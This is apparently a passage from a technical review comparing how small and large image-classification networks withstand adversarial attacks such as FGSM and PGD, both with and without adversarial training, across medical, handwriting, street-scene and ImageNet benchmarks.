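Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that simpler networks are more robust. They advise medical practitioners who lack the resources for a defence to choose the smallest network that is accurate enough on unaltered images.

All five networks were about equally accurate on X-rays before the attack, so low clean accuracy can't explain the gap. The smaller ResNet-8 also beat ResNet-50, which shares its design and training recipe, under PGD on all three tasks.

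But the trend among the ResNets is uneven. On skin images, ResNet-50 did better than ResNet-20, and although it averaged lower than ResNet-8, its results varied so much between training runs that the difference may be chance. On retinal scans, ResNet-50 beat ResNet-8 under FGSM (68.65% against 63.85%). The clean accuracies may also contain a copying error, because the paper lists the same four figures, to two decimal places, for the ResNets on skin images and on retinal scans.

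### Fewer layers but more parameters

CBR-LargeT is the least complex of the five networks only in that it has the fewest layers and no residual connections. Raghu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) designed it for *Transfusion*, a study of medical imaging, and report that it has 8,532,480 parameters. About 6.4 million of these are weights in the last convolution, which applies 7×7 filters from 256 channels to 512 (256 × 512 × 49).

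ResNet-8 has about 78,000 parameters, according to *Efficient Deployment of CNN Models on Multiple In-Memory Computing Units* (2025). That count is for the CIFAR-10 version, but changing the number of classes hardly affects it. CBR-LargeT therefore has about 109 times as many parameters as ResNet-8.

The comparison with ResNet-50 is less certain, because two networks have that name. The ImageNet version has 23.6 million parameters in Raghu and colleagues' medical tests. The CIFAR version has 755,802, and ResNet-32 has 464,154, according to *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017). Rodriguez and colleagues don't say which ResNet-50 they used, but the depths 8, 20 and 32 belong to the CIFAR series, which suggests the small version. If so, CBR-LargeT, the most robust network in the experiment, was also the largest, with about 11 times as many parameters as ResNet-50.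 If they used the ImageNet version, CBR-LargeT was the second largest of the five.

CBR-LargeT also has more parameters than SqueezeNet, ShuffleNet V2 or MobileNet V2, and it has no group convolutions or channel shuffle. Its wide layers, large filters, shallow depth or lack of residual connections could each account for its lead. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that larger networks tended to be more robust than smaller ones of the same design, though not in every family. It also found that size did little to predict robustness across designs. CBR-LargeT and ResNets have different designs, so the second finding applies to comparisons between them.

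Rodriguez and colleagues tested only CBR-LargeT from Raghu and colleagues' family of networks, which also includes CBR-Small, with 2.1 million parameters, and CBR-Tiny, with 1.1 million. Attacking all three would have been a cleaner test of the effect of size, with much less change in design.

### The strength of the attacks

PGD took 20 steps, each a tenth of the budget, which is enough to cross the whole permitted range. Rodriguez and colleagues aimed every attack at the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. With two classes, this is the other class. The retinal scans have four classes, and another wrong class is usually easier to reach, so the retinal figures probably overstate robustness.

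Aiming at a wrong class avoids the vanishing gradients of very confident networks, since the gradient towards a wrong class stays large. Rodriguez and colleagues report no transfer attacks or query attacks, so other forms of gradient masking remain possible. On X-rays, PGD lowered CBR-LargeT's accuracy only slightly more than the one-step FGSM did (to 88.37%, against 88.83%). Either the perturbation budget was too small to affect this network much or the gradients were unreliable for both attacks, and the published tests aren't enough to tell which.

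The skin result is also limited in practice because an attacker could not deliver a change of a tenth of a colour level in an ordinary image file, where rounding to whole levels would erase it.

### The explanation from attention and decision boundaries

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that large networks rely more on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that networks trained to use only these features classify medical images well above chance. That finding doesn't show that smaller networks use fewer of them.

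For evidence, Rodriguez and colleagues drew saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. CBR-LargeT's maps concentrated on the diseased regions, while ResNet-50's were scattered over irrelevant areas. They also projected each network's last-layer outputs onto a plane and found that ResNet-50's images lay closer to the boundary between classes.

The projection discards information, as they acknowledge, and distances in it differ from those an attacker must cover in the original image. Their adversarially trained networks also fit the explanation poorly. After that training, ResNet-50's saliency maps were more focused than ResNet-8's, yet ResNet-8 was more robust on two of the three tasks. Adversarial training also made the networks more robust, even though it made their projected boundaries more complicated.

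### After adversarial training

Rodriguez and colleagues trained the four ResNets against PGD but did not include CBR-LargeT. They tested the results at larger budgets than before:

| Network | X-rays: clean | X-rays: PGD, ε = 10 | Skin: clean | Skin: PGD, ε = 1 | Retina: clean | Retina: PGD, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 94.01% | 82.14% | 88.14% | 82.37% | 78.12% | 47.28% |
| ResNet-20 | 88.27% | 74.05% | 89.56% | 74.49% | 71.01% | 62.56% |
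| ResNet-32 | 84.92% | 72.96% | 88.02% | 80.01% | 62.77% | 57.06% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.90% | 61.11% | 89.64% | 74.92% | 88.67% | 67.95% |

ResNet-8 was the most robust on X-rays and skin images, and ResNet-50 was the most robust on retinal scans. The retinal task has more classes, and a network may need more capacity to solve it under attack. But clean accuracy on that task fell from ResNet-8 to ResNet-32 before rising sharply at ResNet-50, so capacity alone doesn't explain the results. Some of the networks may have trained badly.

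The choice of score matters here too. On retinal scans, dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy gives 91% for ResNet-32, 77% for ResNet-50 and 61% for ResNet-8. ResNet-32 ranks first on this score, but it had the lowest clean accuracy of the three.

The attacks used in training were mild. On skin images and retinal scans, they took five steps, each a tenth of the budget, so they could move a pixel value by at most half the budget from its starting point. On X-rays, the training budget was 3/255, less than a third of the test budget. Training against stronger attacks might have changed the ranking.

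Even this training affected robustness far more than size did. ResNet-50's accuracy on attacked X-rays was 0.83% at ε = 1 without the training and 61.11% at ε = 10 with it. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that among adversarially trained networks, the one with the highest clean accuracy is likely to be the most robust, and that the simplest is the best choice only when clean accuracies are similar.

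### Does an easy task favour a simple network?

The argument for using simple networks on medical images starts from the observation that these tasks don't need much capacity. Raghu and colleagues trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease and measured how often each one ranked a diseased image above a healthy one. ResNet-50 scored 96.4%, CBR-LargeT 96.2% and CBR-Tiny 95.8%. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 had the correct class among its top five guesses for 92% of images, but CBR-Tiny did for only 73.5%.

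When a small network already solves the task, extra capacity adds little accuracy and could instead be used to fit noise or fragile patterns. This is plausible and fits the theoretical argument that if small networks are more robust, the most likely reason is that they fit less noise. But spare capacity might also do nothing. Raghu and colleagues found that the lowest layers of ResNet-50 changed less during training than those of smaller networks, even from a random start. They did not attack the networks, so their study doesn't show whether the unused capacity is harmful.

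Rodriguez later repeated the attacks in a dissertation, *Toward Security and Privacy Enhanced Deep Neural Networks* (2023), using versions of CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) with two, four and ten classes. If simple networks have an advantage on easy tasks, it should be largest on MNIST and shrink as the number of classes grows.

The results did not follow that pattern. On CIFAR-10, simpler networks were more robust with any number of classes, though with all ten their clean accuracy was slightly lower and their advantage under PGD held at budgets below ε = 1. Lightweight networks also had an advantage on CIFAR under two of the query attacks described earlier. On MNIST, the networks were about equally robust with two classes and with ten, and the simpler network was more robust only with four. MNIST may be a poor test, however, because a change of ten colour levels is small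 for bold strokes on a plain background and may have little effect on any network.

The most robust network also varies among other specialised images. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues included defences in their comparison, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust on food images at every resolution. For tracing AI-generated pictures to their source, an adversarially trained MobileNet led at 64 and 128 pixels a side, EfficientNet led at 256, and a classifier built on CLIP, a large pretrained model, led at 400.

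### Few classes and few images

With only two classes, a network can score fairly well under attack without being useful. If half the test images show pneumonia, a network that labels every image "pneumonia" scores 50% under any attack. ResNet-8's 53.30% on skin images is barely above that level, and ResNet-50's 43.63% is below it, although both networks were about 95% accurate before the attack.

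Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) report results that show this effect in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*. They tested seven large networks against universal perturbations, each a single change that fools a network on most images. On chest X-rays, under an ℓ2 budget, the share of images whose predicted class changed was about 50% for the two VGG networks and 68% to 82% for the others. The lower share does not show that the VGG networks are more robust, because under attack VGG-16 labelled most images as pneumonia and VGG-19 labelled most as normal. When two classes are equally common, a network that gives every image the same label changes only about half its predictions.

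On skin images in seven classes, the same attack changed 88% to 95% of each network's predictions. Hirano and colleagues concluded that network design matters very little. Rodriguez and colleagues object that all seven networks are larger than a medical task needs, so the study provides no evidence about small networks.

Small test sets add uncertainty. Rodriguez and colleagues attacked about 150 images per class, or 300 for each two-class task. At that size, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of almost six percentage points in a single run. Averaging over ten runs reduces the error, and the gap between CBR-LargeT and the ResNets on X-rays is far too large to be chance. But they report no spread for the adversarially trained networks, and on skin images ResNet-8's lead over ResNet-32 is only about seven images in 300.

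### Arabic handwriting

In *Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition*, El Khayati, Semma and colleagues (2026) attacked four lightweight networks, each with 1.2 to 2.5 million parameters, on two collections of handwritten characters, IFHCDB (12,440 test images) and AHCD (3,360). Pixle is a query attack that rearranges pixels, and Square is the query attack in AutoAttack. They made the PGD examples on EfficientNet and transferred them to the target networks. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

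| Network and dataset | Clean | Random noise | Pixle | Square | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, IFHCDB | 95.01 | 46.27 | 0.00 | 41.81 | 58.83 |
| ShuffleNet V2, IFHCDB | 97.82 | 28.99 | 0.00 | 24.88 | 10.92 |
| MobileNetV3-Small, IFHCDB | 98.08 | 28.17 | 0.02 | 23.85 | 85.21 |
| MnasNet, IFHCDB | 91.97 | 24.70 | 5.42 | 9.60 | 3.98 |
| SqueezeNet, AHCD | 95.00 | 7.65 | 84.13 | 5.69 | 65.73 |
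| ShuffleNet V2, AHCD | 95.15 | 3.57 | 0.51 | 3.54 | 17.80 |
| MobileNetV3-Small, AHCD | 94.91 | 3.54 | 0.21 | 3.54 | 50.01 |
| MnasNet, AHCD | 86.13 | 9.05 | 0.06 | 2.80 | 19.83 |

ShuffleNet fell to almost zero under Pixle on both datasets and to 3.54% under Square on AHCD, but it kept 24.88% under Square on IFHCDB. SqueezeNet kept 84.13% under Pixle on AHCD but nothing on IFHCDB. El Khayati and colleagues suggest that SqueezeNet may generalise better on simpler data, but they leave the cause to future research. Alternatively, Pixle may have failed against SqueezeNet on AHCD for a technical reason, since it defeated every other network on both datasets.

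The random-noise column suggests that the changes to the images were large. The Arabic alphabet has 28 letters, so a network that gives the same answer every time scores about 3.6% on a balanced test. Random noise alone reduced ShuffleNet's and MobileNet's accuracy on AHCD to that level. El Khayati and colleagues give no perturbation budgets, so their results don't show how robust these networks are to the small changes used in a standard test.

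The study's targets included no large network, so it can't show whether lightweight networks are more or less robust than large ones. But networks of similar size can differ greatly in robustness. SqueezeNet and this half-width ShuffleNet have 1.2 and 1.4 million parameters, yet under transferred PGD on IFHCDB, SqueezeNet kept 58.83% and ShuffleNet only 10.92%. These results show no sign that the channel shuffle protects a network from transferred attacks.

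Mukta and colleagues, who compared MobileNet V2 with ResNet-50, also attacked the compact EfficientNet-B0. At the smallest budget, about an eighth of a colour level, FGSM fooled EfficientNet-B0 on all 500 images and the smaller MobileNet V2 slightly less often. However, adversarial examples made for either MobileNet V2 or ResNet-50 fooled the other network 100% of the time at every budget, while the white-box attack succeeded less often at the smallest one. Changes made for one network rarely work better on another, so an error in processing the images may have inflated the success rates.

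### Street scenes

Semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel in an image, is much harder than deciding whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr tested segmentation networks on 500 street scenes from Cityscapes, a dataset with 19 classes such as road and pedestrian. They scored each network by its intersection over union (IoU), averaged over the classes. The IoU for a class is the number of pixels that both the network and the correct labelling assign to it, divided by the number that either assigns to it.

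E-Net and ICNet are lightweight networks designed for real-time use. E-Net has about 400,000 parameters, which take up 1.5 MB, while Dilated-Net's take up 512.6 MB. The table gives IoU in per cent and budgets in colour levels. Iterative FGSM is a form of PGD that starts from the original image.

| Network | Size (MB) | Clean | FGSM, ε = 1 | FGSM, ε = 8 | Iterative FGSM, ε = 1 | Iterative FGSM, ε = 8 |
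|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-Net | 1.5 | 53.4 | 31.0 | 5.8 | 22.6 | 5.7 |
| ICNet | 30.1 | 56.5 | 35.5 | 4.5 | 30.9 | 7.6 |
| PSPNet | 260.2 | 74.4 | 48.9 | 16.0 | 40.2 | 8.9 |
| Dilated-Net | 512.6 | 62.3 | 31.6 | 13.3 | 31.4 | 5.1 |

Arnab and colleagues conclude that two lightweight networks, E-Net and ICNet, are about as vulnerable as Dilated-Net. Under FGSM with ε = 1, E-Net kept 58% of its clean score, ICNet 63% and Dilated-Net 51%. With ε = 8, the order reversed, and Dilated-Net kept 21%, E-Net 11% and ICNet 8%.

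Arnab and colleagues attribute the small networks' relatively good results to residual connections, which E-Net and ICNet have and Dilated-Net lacks. PSPNet is a better large network for comparison because it also has residual connections. It had the highest IoU of the four in every column, although under iterative FGSM ICNet kept a slightly larger share of its clean score (55% against 54% at ε = 1). Residual connections can't be a general explanation for robustness, since CBR-LargeT has none and beat every ResNet on the medical images.

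On this harder task, the small networks were less accurate than the large ones even before the attack. ICNet scored lower partly because the test used half-resolution images to save memory. At full resolution, its clean IoU is 67.2%, close to Dilated-Net's 68.6%.

The iterative attack was also weak by later standards. It took only two steps at ε = 1 and ten at ε = 8, and at ε = 8 ICNet scored higher under it than under the one-step attack. Stronger attacks would probably lower all the scores and could change the networks' ranking.

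## Adversarial training of small and large networks

When a small and a large network receive the same adversarial training, the larger one usually classifies more attacked images correctly. A well-designed network can be more robust than a poorly designed one several times its size, but enlarging the well-designed network generally makes it even more robust. The main exception is the last part of wide residual networks, where removing layers or channels can improve robustness. Searches found no reliable figure for the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ShuffleNet.

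Comparing networks after adversarial training is fairer than comparing undefended ones because every network gets the same defence. Standard training doesn't optimise for robustness, so any difference in robustness between two undefended networks is a by-product of their design, optimiser or data augmentation. Adversarially trained networks also keep a substantial share of their accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets, while undefended networks of every size fall to almost zero. A shared training recipe can still favour some designs, as it did with undefended networks.

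### Why capacity should matter

Let ρ(θ) be the average worst-case loss that adversarial training tries to minimise, for a network with weights θ. A wide network can copy a narrow network of the same design by setting its extra weights to zero. The lowest worst-case loss that the wide network can reach is therefore no higher than the narrow network's:

min ρ(θ) over wide networks ≤ min ρ(θ) over narrow networks.

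This doesn't guarantee that training will find the minimum. Training also minimises the loss on the training images, and a low loss may not carry over to new images.

Madry and colleagues tested the effect of capacity in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, they started with a network of two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and repeatedly doubled its width. After adversarial training with PGD, the smallest networks gave every digit the same label, although standard training could make them accurate.

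On CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues compared a ResNet with a version that had ten times as many channels in most layers. A convolution with ten times as many input and output channels has a hundred times as many weights. The perturbation budget was 8/255. The last column gives the average loss on the kind of images used in training.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD | Training loss |
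|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Narrow | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
| Standard | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
| FGSM | Narrow | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |
| PGD | Narrow | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

After PGD training, the wide network was 7.9 percentage points more accurate than the narrow one on clean images and 2.1 points more accurate under PGD. But the narrow network kept 55% of its clean accuracy under PGD, against 52% for the wide one, so it would look more robust in a study that reported only attack success rates.

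The training losses help explain why the gain under attack was so small. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so the narrow network's loss of 1.11 corresponds to a typical probability of 33%, and the wide network's loss of 0.0218 to 98%. The narrow network could not fit the attacked training images. The wide network fitted them almost perfectly but still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images, so its main problem was generalisation.

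Capacity didn't help when the training attack was too weak. Both networks trained with FGSM correctly classified over 90% of FGSM examples but no PGD examples. The same failure affects a later experiment on ShuffleNet.

### ShuffleNet's loss of clean accuracy

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained ten network architectures on ImageNet with and without adversarial training, including ShuffleNet, MobileNet V2 and MnasNet. All networks were trained with the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule for 90 passes through the data. Adversarial training used examples generated by a three-step PGD attack. The table gives clean accuracy after standard training and after adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, this budget changes each colour value by about 2 on the 0–255 scale.

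| Network | Standard training | Adversarial training | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet | 64.25% | 42.87% | 21.38 |
| MnasNet | 60.97% | 41.03% | 19.94 |
| VGG-16 | 73.66% | 56.78% | 16.88 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 53.12% | 16.67 |
| MobileNet V2 | 65.26% | 50.05% | 15.21 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.80% | 62.83% | 12.97 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.32% | 65.92% | 11.40 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.37% | 66.12% | 11.25 |
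| ResNet-50, double width | 76.97% | 66.90% | 10.07 |
| ResNet-50, quadruple width | 77.91% | 69.67% | 8.24 |

ShuffleNet lost the most accuracy and the widest ResNet lost the least. Each doubling of ResNet-50's width reduced the drop in accuracy. Parameter count doesn't explain the full ranking, because VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters and lost more accuracy than MobileNet V2, which has 3.5 million.

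The disadvantage of a small network also grew with the perturbation budget used in training. In a separate series with ℓ∞ budgets, the double-width ResNet-50's lead over ResNet-18 in accuracy on clean images rose from 7.2 points with standard training to 9.7 points at 0.5/255, 12.7 points at 2/255 and 18.7 points at 8/255. This may be because a network needs more capacity to classify a larger region around each image correctly.

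The training recipe may have held back the lightweight networks. Without an attack, MobileNet V2 reached only 65.26% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for PyTorch's pretrained version, while ResNet-50 came within half a point of PyTorch's older pretrained version. Salman and colleagues trained with SGD. Tang and colleagues found that lightweight networks often do better with AdamW than with SGD, which would lead us to expect such a shortfall.

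These figures are all clean accuracies, because Salman and colleagues were studying how well robust networks adapt to new tasks. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. ShuffleNet's robust accuracy is therefore at most 42.87%, and ResNeXt-50's is at most 65.92%. These limits don't prove that ResNeXt-50 is more robust, but for the two to tie at 35%, the attack would have to lower ResNeXt-50's accuracy by about 31 points and ShuffleNet's by only about 8.

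*RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists AutoAttack results for three of Salman and colleagues' other networks, in versions trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and attacked at the same budget. ResNet-18, with 12 million parameters, has a robust accuracy of 25.32%. ResNet-50, with 26 million, has 34.96%, and its double-width version, with 69 million, has 38.14%. The share of clean accuracy kept under attack also rises with size, from 48% for ResNet-18 to 55% for ResNet-50 and 56% for the double-width version. The larger networks therefore do better on both measures here, unlike in Madry and colleagues' experiment.

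### A direct test that failed for ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet

Peng and colleagues also trained small and large ImageNet networks themselves with fast adversarial training. This method generates each training example with a single FGSM step and needs only 15 passes through the data. They trained every network with a budget of 5/255 and attacked it with ten-step PGD. These are some of the results:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
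|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| MobileNet V2 | 4 | 41.60% | 31.23% | 21.89% | 8.94% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 | 48.78% | 37.74% | 26.90% | 10.92% |
| ShuffleNet V2, double width | 7 | 49.99% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8 | 52.29% | 40.06% | 28.72% | 12.23% |
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 46.59% | 35.05% | 24.64% | 9.95% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 56.09% | 42.66% | 30.43% | 12.61% |
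| ResNet-101 | 45 | 58.04% | 45.72% | 33.90% | 15.93% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 61.55% | 48.50% | 35.85% | 15.87% |

The training of ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet appears to have failed, so their complete lack of robustness in these results doesn't show how robust either network could be.

ShuffleNet classified half of the clean images correctly and almost none of the attacked ones. This is typical of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to withstand the single FGSM step used in training but stays vulnerable to attacks that take several smaller steps. Madry and colleagues' networks failed in the same way after FGSM training. Larger networks can also have this problem. When Peng and colleagues reduced the filters in ResNet-50's first layer from 7×7 to 5×5, its clean accuracy rose to 59.59% but its accuracy under PGD at 4/255 fell from 30.43% to 0.09%.

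ShuffleNet V2 also starts with small (3×3) filters, which may have contributed to its failure. But MobileNet V2 starts with 3×3 filters too and trained normally, so filter size can't be the only cause. Training against a multi-step attack, as Salman and colleagues did, would probably have avoided the problem.

SqueezeNet's 0.10% is the accuracy expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. The network may lack the capacity for the task, like the smallest MNIST networks. Or the learning rate may have been too high for a network without batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values and makes training more stable. One training run is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

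Among the networks that trained successfully, MobileNet V2 was less robust than every ResNet, and larger ResNets were generally more robust. MobileNet V2 also kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy than ResNet-152 at a perturbation budget of 4/255 (53% against 58%). But EfficientNet-B0 beat ResNet-18 at every budget with less than half as many parameters, so a compact network can be more robust than a larger one of a different design.

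Fast training gives a rough ranking rather than each network's best result. Slower, three-step training raised ResNet-50's accuracy under the same attack at 4/255 from 30.43% to 39.66%. Peng and colleagues trained three networks of similar size with both methods and got the same ranking from each, but they didn't repeat this check for the lightweight networks.

### Grouped and dense convolutions at equal cost

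ShuffleNet's designers used grouped convolutions to reduce the number of weights, which let them add more channels. To test this approach under adversarial training, Peng and colleagues split the 3×3 convolutions of ResNet-50 into groups and widened the network until it again had about 26 million parameters. They trained all the versions with the same fast adversarial training.

| Groups in the 3×3 convolutions | Clean accuracy | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
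|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 56.09% | 30.43% | 12.61% |
| 2 | 57.31% | 32.09% | 13.91% |
| 4 | 56.28% | 31.52% | 13.33% |
| 8 | 56.54% | 30.07% | 12.86% |
| 16 | 54.83% | 31.03% | 13.28% |
| One per channel (depthwise) | 55.17% | 30.45% | 12.72% |

Two groups gave the best result, 1.7 points above the dense version at 4/255. The depthwise version, which has the most extreme grouping, was no more robust than the dense one. Robustness did not rise with the number of groups, as it should have if grouping itself blocked perturbations. The table has one figure per version and no measure of variation between training runs, so differences of a point or less may be chance.

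How a designer uses the weights saved by grouping may matter more than the number of groups. ResNeXt-50 has 32 groups and about as many parameters as ResNet-50, and it scored 33.08% at 4/255 in the same study. Its extra channels are mainly in the grouped 3×3 layers, while Peng and colleagues widened all layers in a block proportionally.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, compared networks matched in both parameters and computation. They replaced the dense 3×3 convolutions in a residual network of about 265 million parameters with four-group convolutions, and trained both versions adversarially several times on each dataset. They attacked the networks with 20-step PGD and with a 40-step attack that uses the Carlini–Wagner loss, both with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations.

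| Dataset and attack | Dense | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 57.49% ± 0.21 | 57.50% ± 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 55.07% ± 0.10 | 55.53% ± 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 32.08% ± 0.26 | 31.63% ± 0.36 |
| CIFAR-100, Carlini–Wagner | 28.61% ± 0.17 | 28.80% ± 0.18 |

Huang, Lu and colleagues tested several sizes and concluded that grouping consistently helps this type of block, but at this size the effect is half a point or less in either direction. They also found that grouping made a simpler type of residual block less robust.

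Both experiments suggest that grouping the 3×3 convolutions reduces robustness little or not at all if the saved weights are used to widen the network. Gorbunov and colleagues found something similar: their grouped network had almost the same certified accuracy as a dense one. But neither study's networks had a channel shuffle, and both kept the surrounding 1×1 convolutions dense. The original ShuffleNet groups the 1×1 convolutions too, so its most distinctive combination, grouped 1×1 convolutions with a channel shuffle, remains untested.

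Peng and colleagues also tested the shape of MobileNet V2's blocks, which widen the channels before the 3×3 convolution and narrow them afterwards. At equal parameter count, a ResNet-50 with fourfold widening scored 25.30% at 4/255, about five points less than the usual version, which narrows the channels to a quarter. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MobileNet because these 3×3 convolutions were dense, so the widening used up most of the parameters and left very few channels elsewhere. MobileNet's depthwise convolutions need far fewer parameters at the same width.

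The two studies had different results for squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which adjust a network's channels and which Juraev and colleagues partly credited for MobileNetV3's robustness. Peng and colleagues found that adding them to ResNet-50 raised accuracy at 4/255 from 30.43% to 32.64%, with about 2 million extra parameters. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that the ordinary version of the block lowered accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 57.49% to 56.87%, and that adding a path around the block raised it to 57.86%. Whether a component improves robustness may therefore depend on the network and dataset.

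### Where removing capacity helps

The best evidence that a smaller network can be more robust under adversarial training comes from Huang, Wang and colleagues, whose theorem on width and depth appeared earlier. They studied WideResNet-34-10, a common choice for defended classifiers. It has three stages of five residual blocks each. Channels double from one stage to the next, from 160 to 320 to 640, while the height and width of the feature maps halve.

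One study compared 125 networks, covering every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 blocks per stage. All were adversarially trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 and tested against a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. Some networks with over 80 million parameters were less robust than others with only 20 million. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by about six percentage points. The standard arrangement, with five blocks in every stage, ranked 45th.

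The most robust network had nine blocks in its first stage, seven in its second and one in its third. When Huang, Wang and colleagues changed one stage at a time, removing blocks from either of the first two stages made the network less robust, but removing them from the last stage made it more robust.

The most robust network has 22.2 million parameters, about half as many as the standard one, but it needs more computation. Counted layer by layer, it uses about 7.6 billion operations, compared with 6.7 billion for the standard network. This is because moving blocks from the last stage to the first saves parameters but not computation. A 3×3 convolution in the last stage has 9 × 640 × 640 weights, 16 times as many as one in the first stage with 160 channels, but it applies them at 64 positions instead of 1,024, so the two need the same amount of computation.

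Narrowing the last stage from 640 channels to 256 reduces the network to 17 million parameters and about 4.8 billion operations, and it is about as robust as the best of the 125, at roughly 54%. The design, training and data stayed the same, so removing parameters helped in this case. But narrowing the last stage further, to 128 channels, made the network less robust.

Two later studies found that a smaller last stage can make a network more robust. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained 343 networks with different depths and 512 with different widths, and the most robust ones tended to have fewer blocks and narrower layers in the last stage. On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues found that a four-stage network did best with only one block in its last stage. They added blocks to earlier stages to keep the total at about 26 million parameters, so the rise in accuracy at 4/255 from 30.43% to 33.33% came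 from redistributing capacity rather than reducing it.

None of this easily applies to SqueezeNet or ShuffleNet. The narrowed WideResNet still has about seven times as many parameters as ShuffleNet V2, and its first two stages keep their full width. Lightweight networks are narrow even in their early layers, where Huang, Wang and colleagues found that reducing capacity does harm.

### Better designs at half the size

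Enlarging a small network is a simple way to test whether it is more robust because it is small or because it is better designed. If its small size is the reason, the enlarged version should be less robust.

Huang, Lu and colleagues designed a family of networks called RobustResNet, which have redesigned blocks, are deeper and narrower than WideResNets, and have less capacity in the last stage. The table compares the two families on CIFAR-10 at similar amounts of computation. All the networks had the same adversarial training, and the attack was AutoAttack at 8/255.

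| Computation (billions of operations) | WideResNet parameters (millions) | WideResNet robust accuracy | RobustResNet parameters (millions) | RobustResNet robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 | 36.5 | 51.66% | 19.2 | 54.42% |
| About 10 | 66.5 | 51.97% | 39.0 | 55.49% |
| About 19 | 128 | 52.63% | 75.9 | 55.84% |
| About 39 | 267 | 52.80% | 147 | 56.29% |

RobustResNets and WideResNets both become more robust at every step up in size. The smallest RobustResNet is still more robust than the largest WideResNet, which has 14 times as many parameters, so its advantage comes from its design rather than its smaller size.

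But the gains from size are small. Increasing the parameters more than sevenfold raises robustness by 1.1 points for the WideResNet and 1.9 for the RobustResNet, while changing the design and keeping computation the same raises it by about three. On CIFAR-100, the largest WideResNet is slightly less robust than the next largest (26.12% against 26.28%).

On ImageNet, a better design again outweighed a difference in size. Peng and colleagues combined the changes that had helped ResNet-50 into a new family, RobArch, and trained it with Salman and colleagues' recipe. The 26-million-parameter version has a robust accuracy of 44.14% under AutoAttack at 4/255, six points above the double-width ResNet-50, which has 69 million parameters and had the same training. RobArch still gains from being larger, with robust accuracy rising to 46.26% at 46 million parameters and 48.94% at 104 million.

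The smallest networks in these two families have 19 and 26 million parameters, so they are small only by the standards of adversarial training. Their results show that a carefully designed network can do without many of a WideResNet's parameters, but they don't cover networks with only one or two million.

### Computer-designed networks

In *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019), Guo, Yang and colleagues studied networks closer in size to lightweight ones. They used a computer search to find ways of connecting the layers inside a repeated block, called a cell, that help a network withstand attack after adversarial training. They adversarially trained one large network, called a supernet, drew 1,000 smaller networks from it, trained each a little further and attacked them all.

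Networks with more connections tended to be more robust, but many of those connections contained convolutions, so densely connected cells usually had more parameters too. Robust accuracy also rose steadily with the number of convolutions. The search therefore can't fully separate the effect of denser connections from the effect of capacity.

From the results, Guo and colleagues built a family called RobNet and trained it from scratch with PGD on CIFAR-10. These are some of its scores against 100-step PGD at 8/255, beside those of standard designs with the same training:

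| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-small | 4.4 | 78.05% | 48.07% |
| RobNet-medium | 5.7 | 78.33% | 48.96% |
| RobNet-large | 6.9 | 78.57% | 49.24% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.4 | 85.69% | 50.26% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 | 82.72% | 47.46% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 79.15% | 45.35% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 | 86.43% | 46.90% |

RobNet-small was more robust than WideResNet-28-10 with about an eighth of the parameters, but within the RobNet family, robustness still rose with size. RobNet-large-v2 uses the same cells as RobNet-large but has more of them and more channels. Its accuracy was one point higher under attack and seven points higher on clean images, so the extra capacity again mostly improved clean accuracy.

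RobNet's convolutions all pair a depthwise step with a 1×1 step, as in MobileNet, and its results show that such a network can reach a respectable robust accuracy. They don't establish whether depthwise convolutions help or hurt, because the search did not include a dense 3×3 convolution as an alternative.

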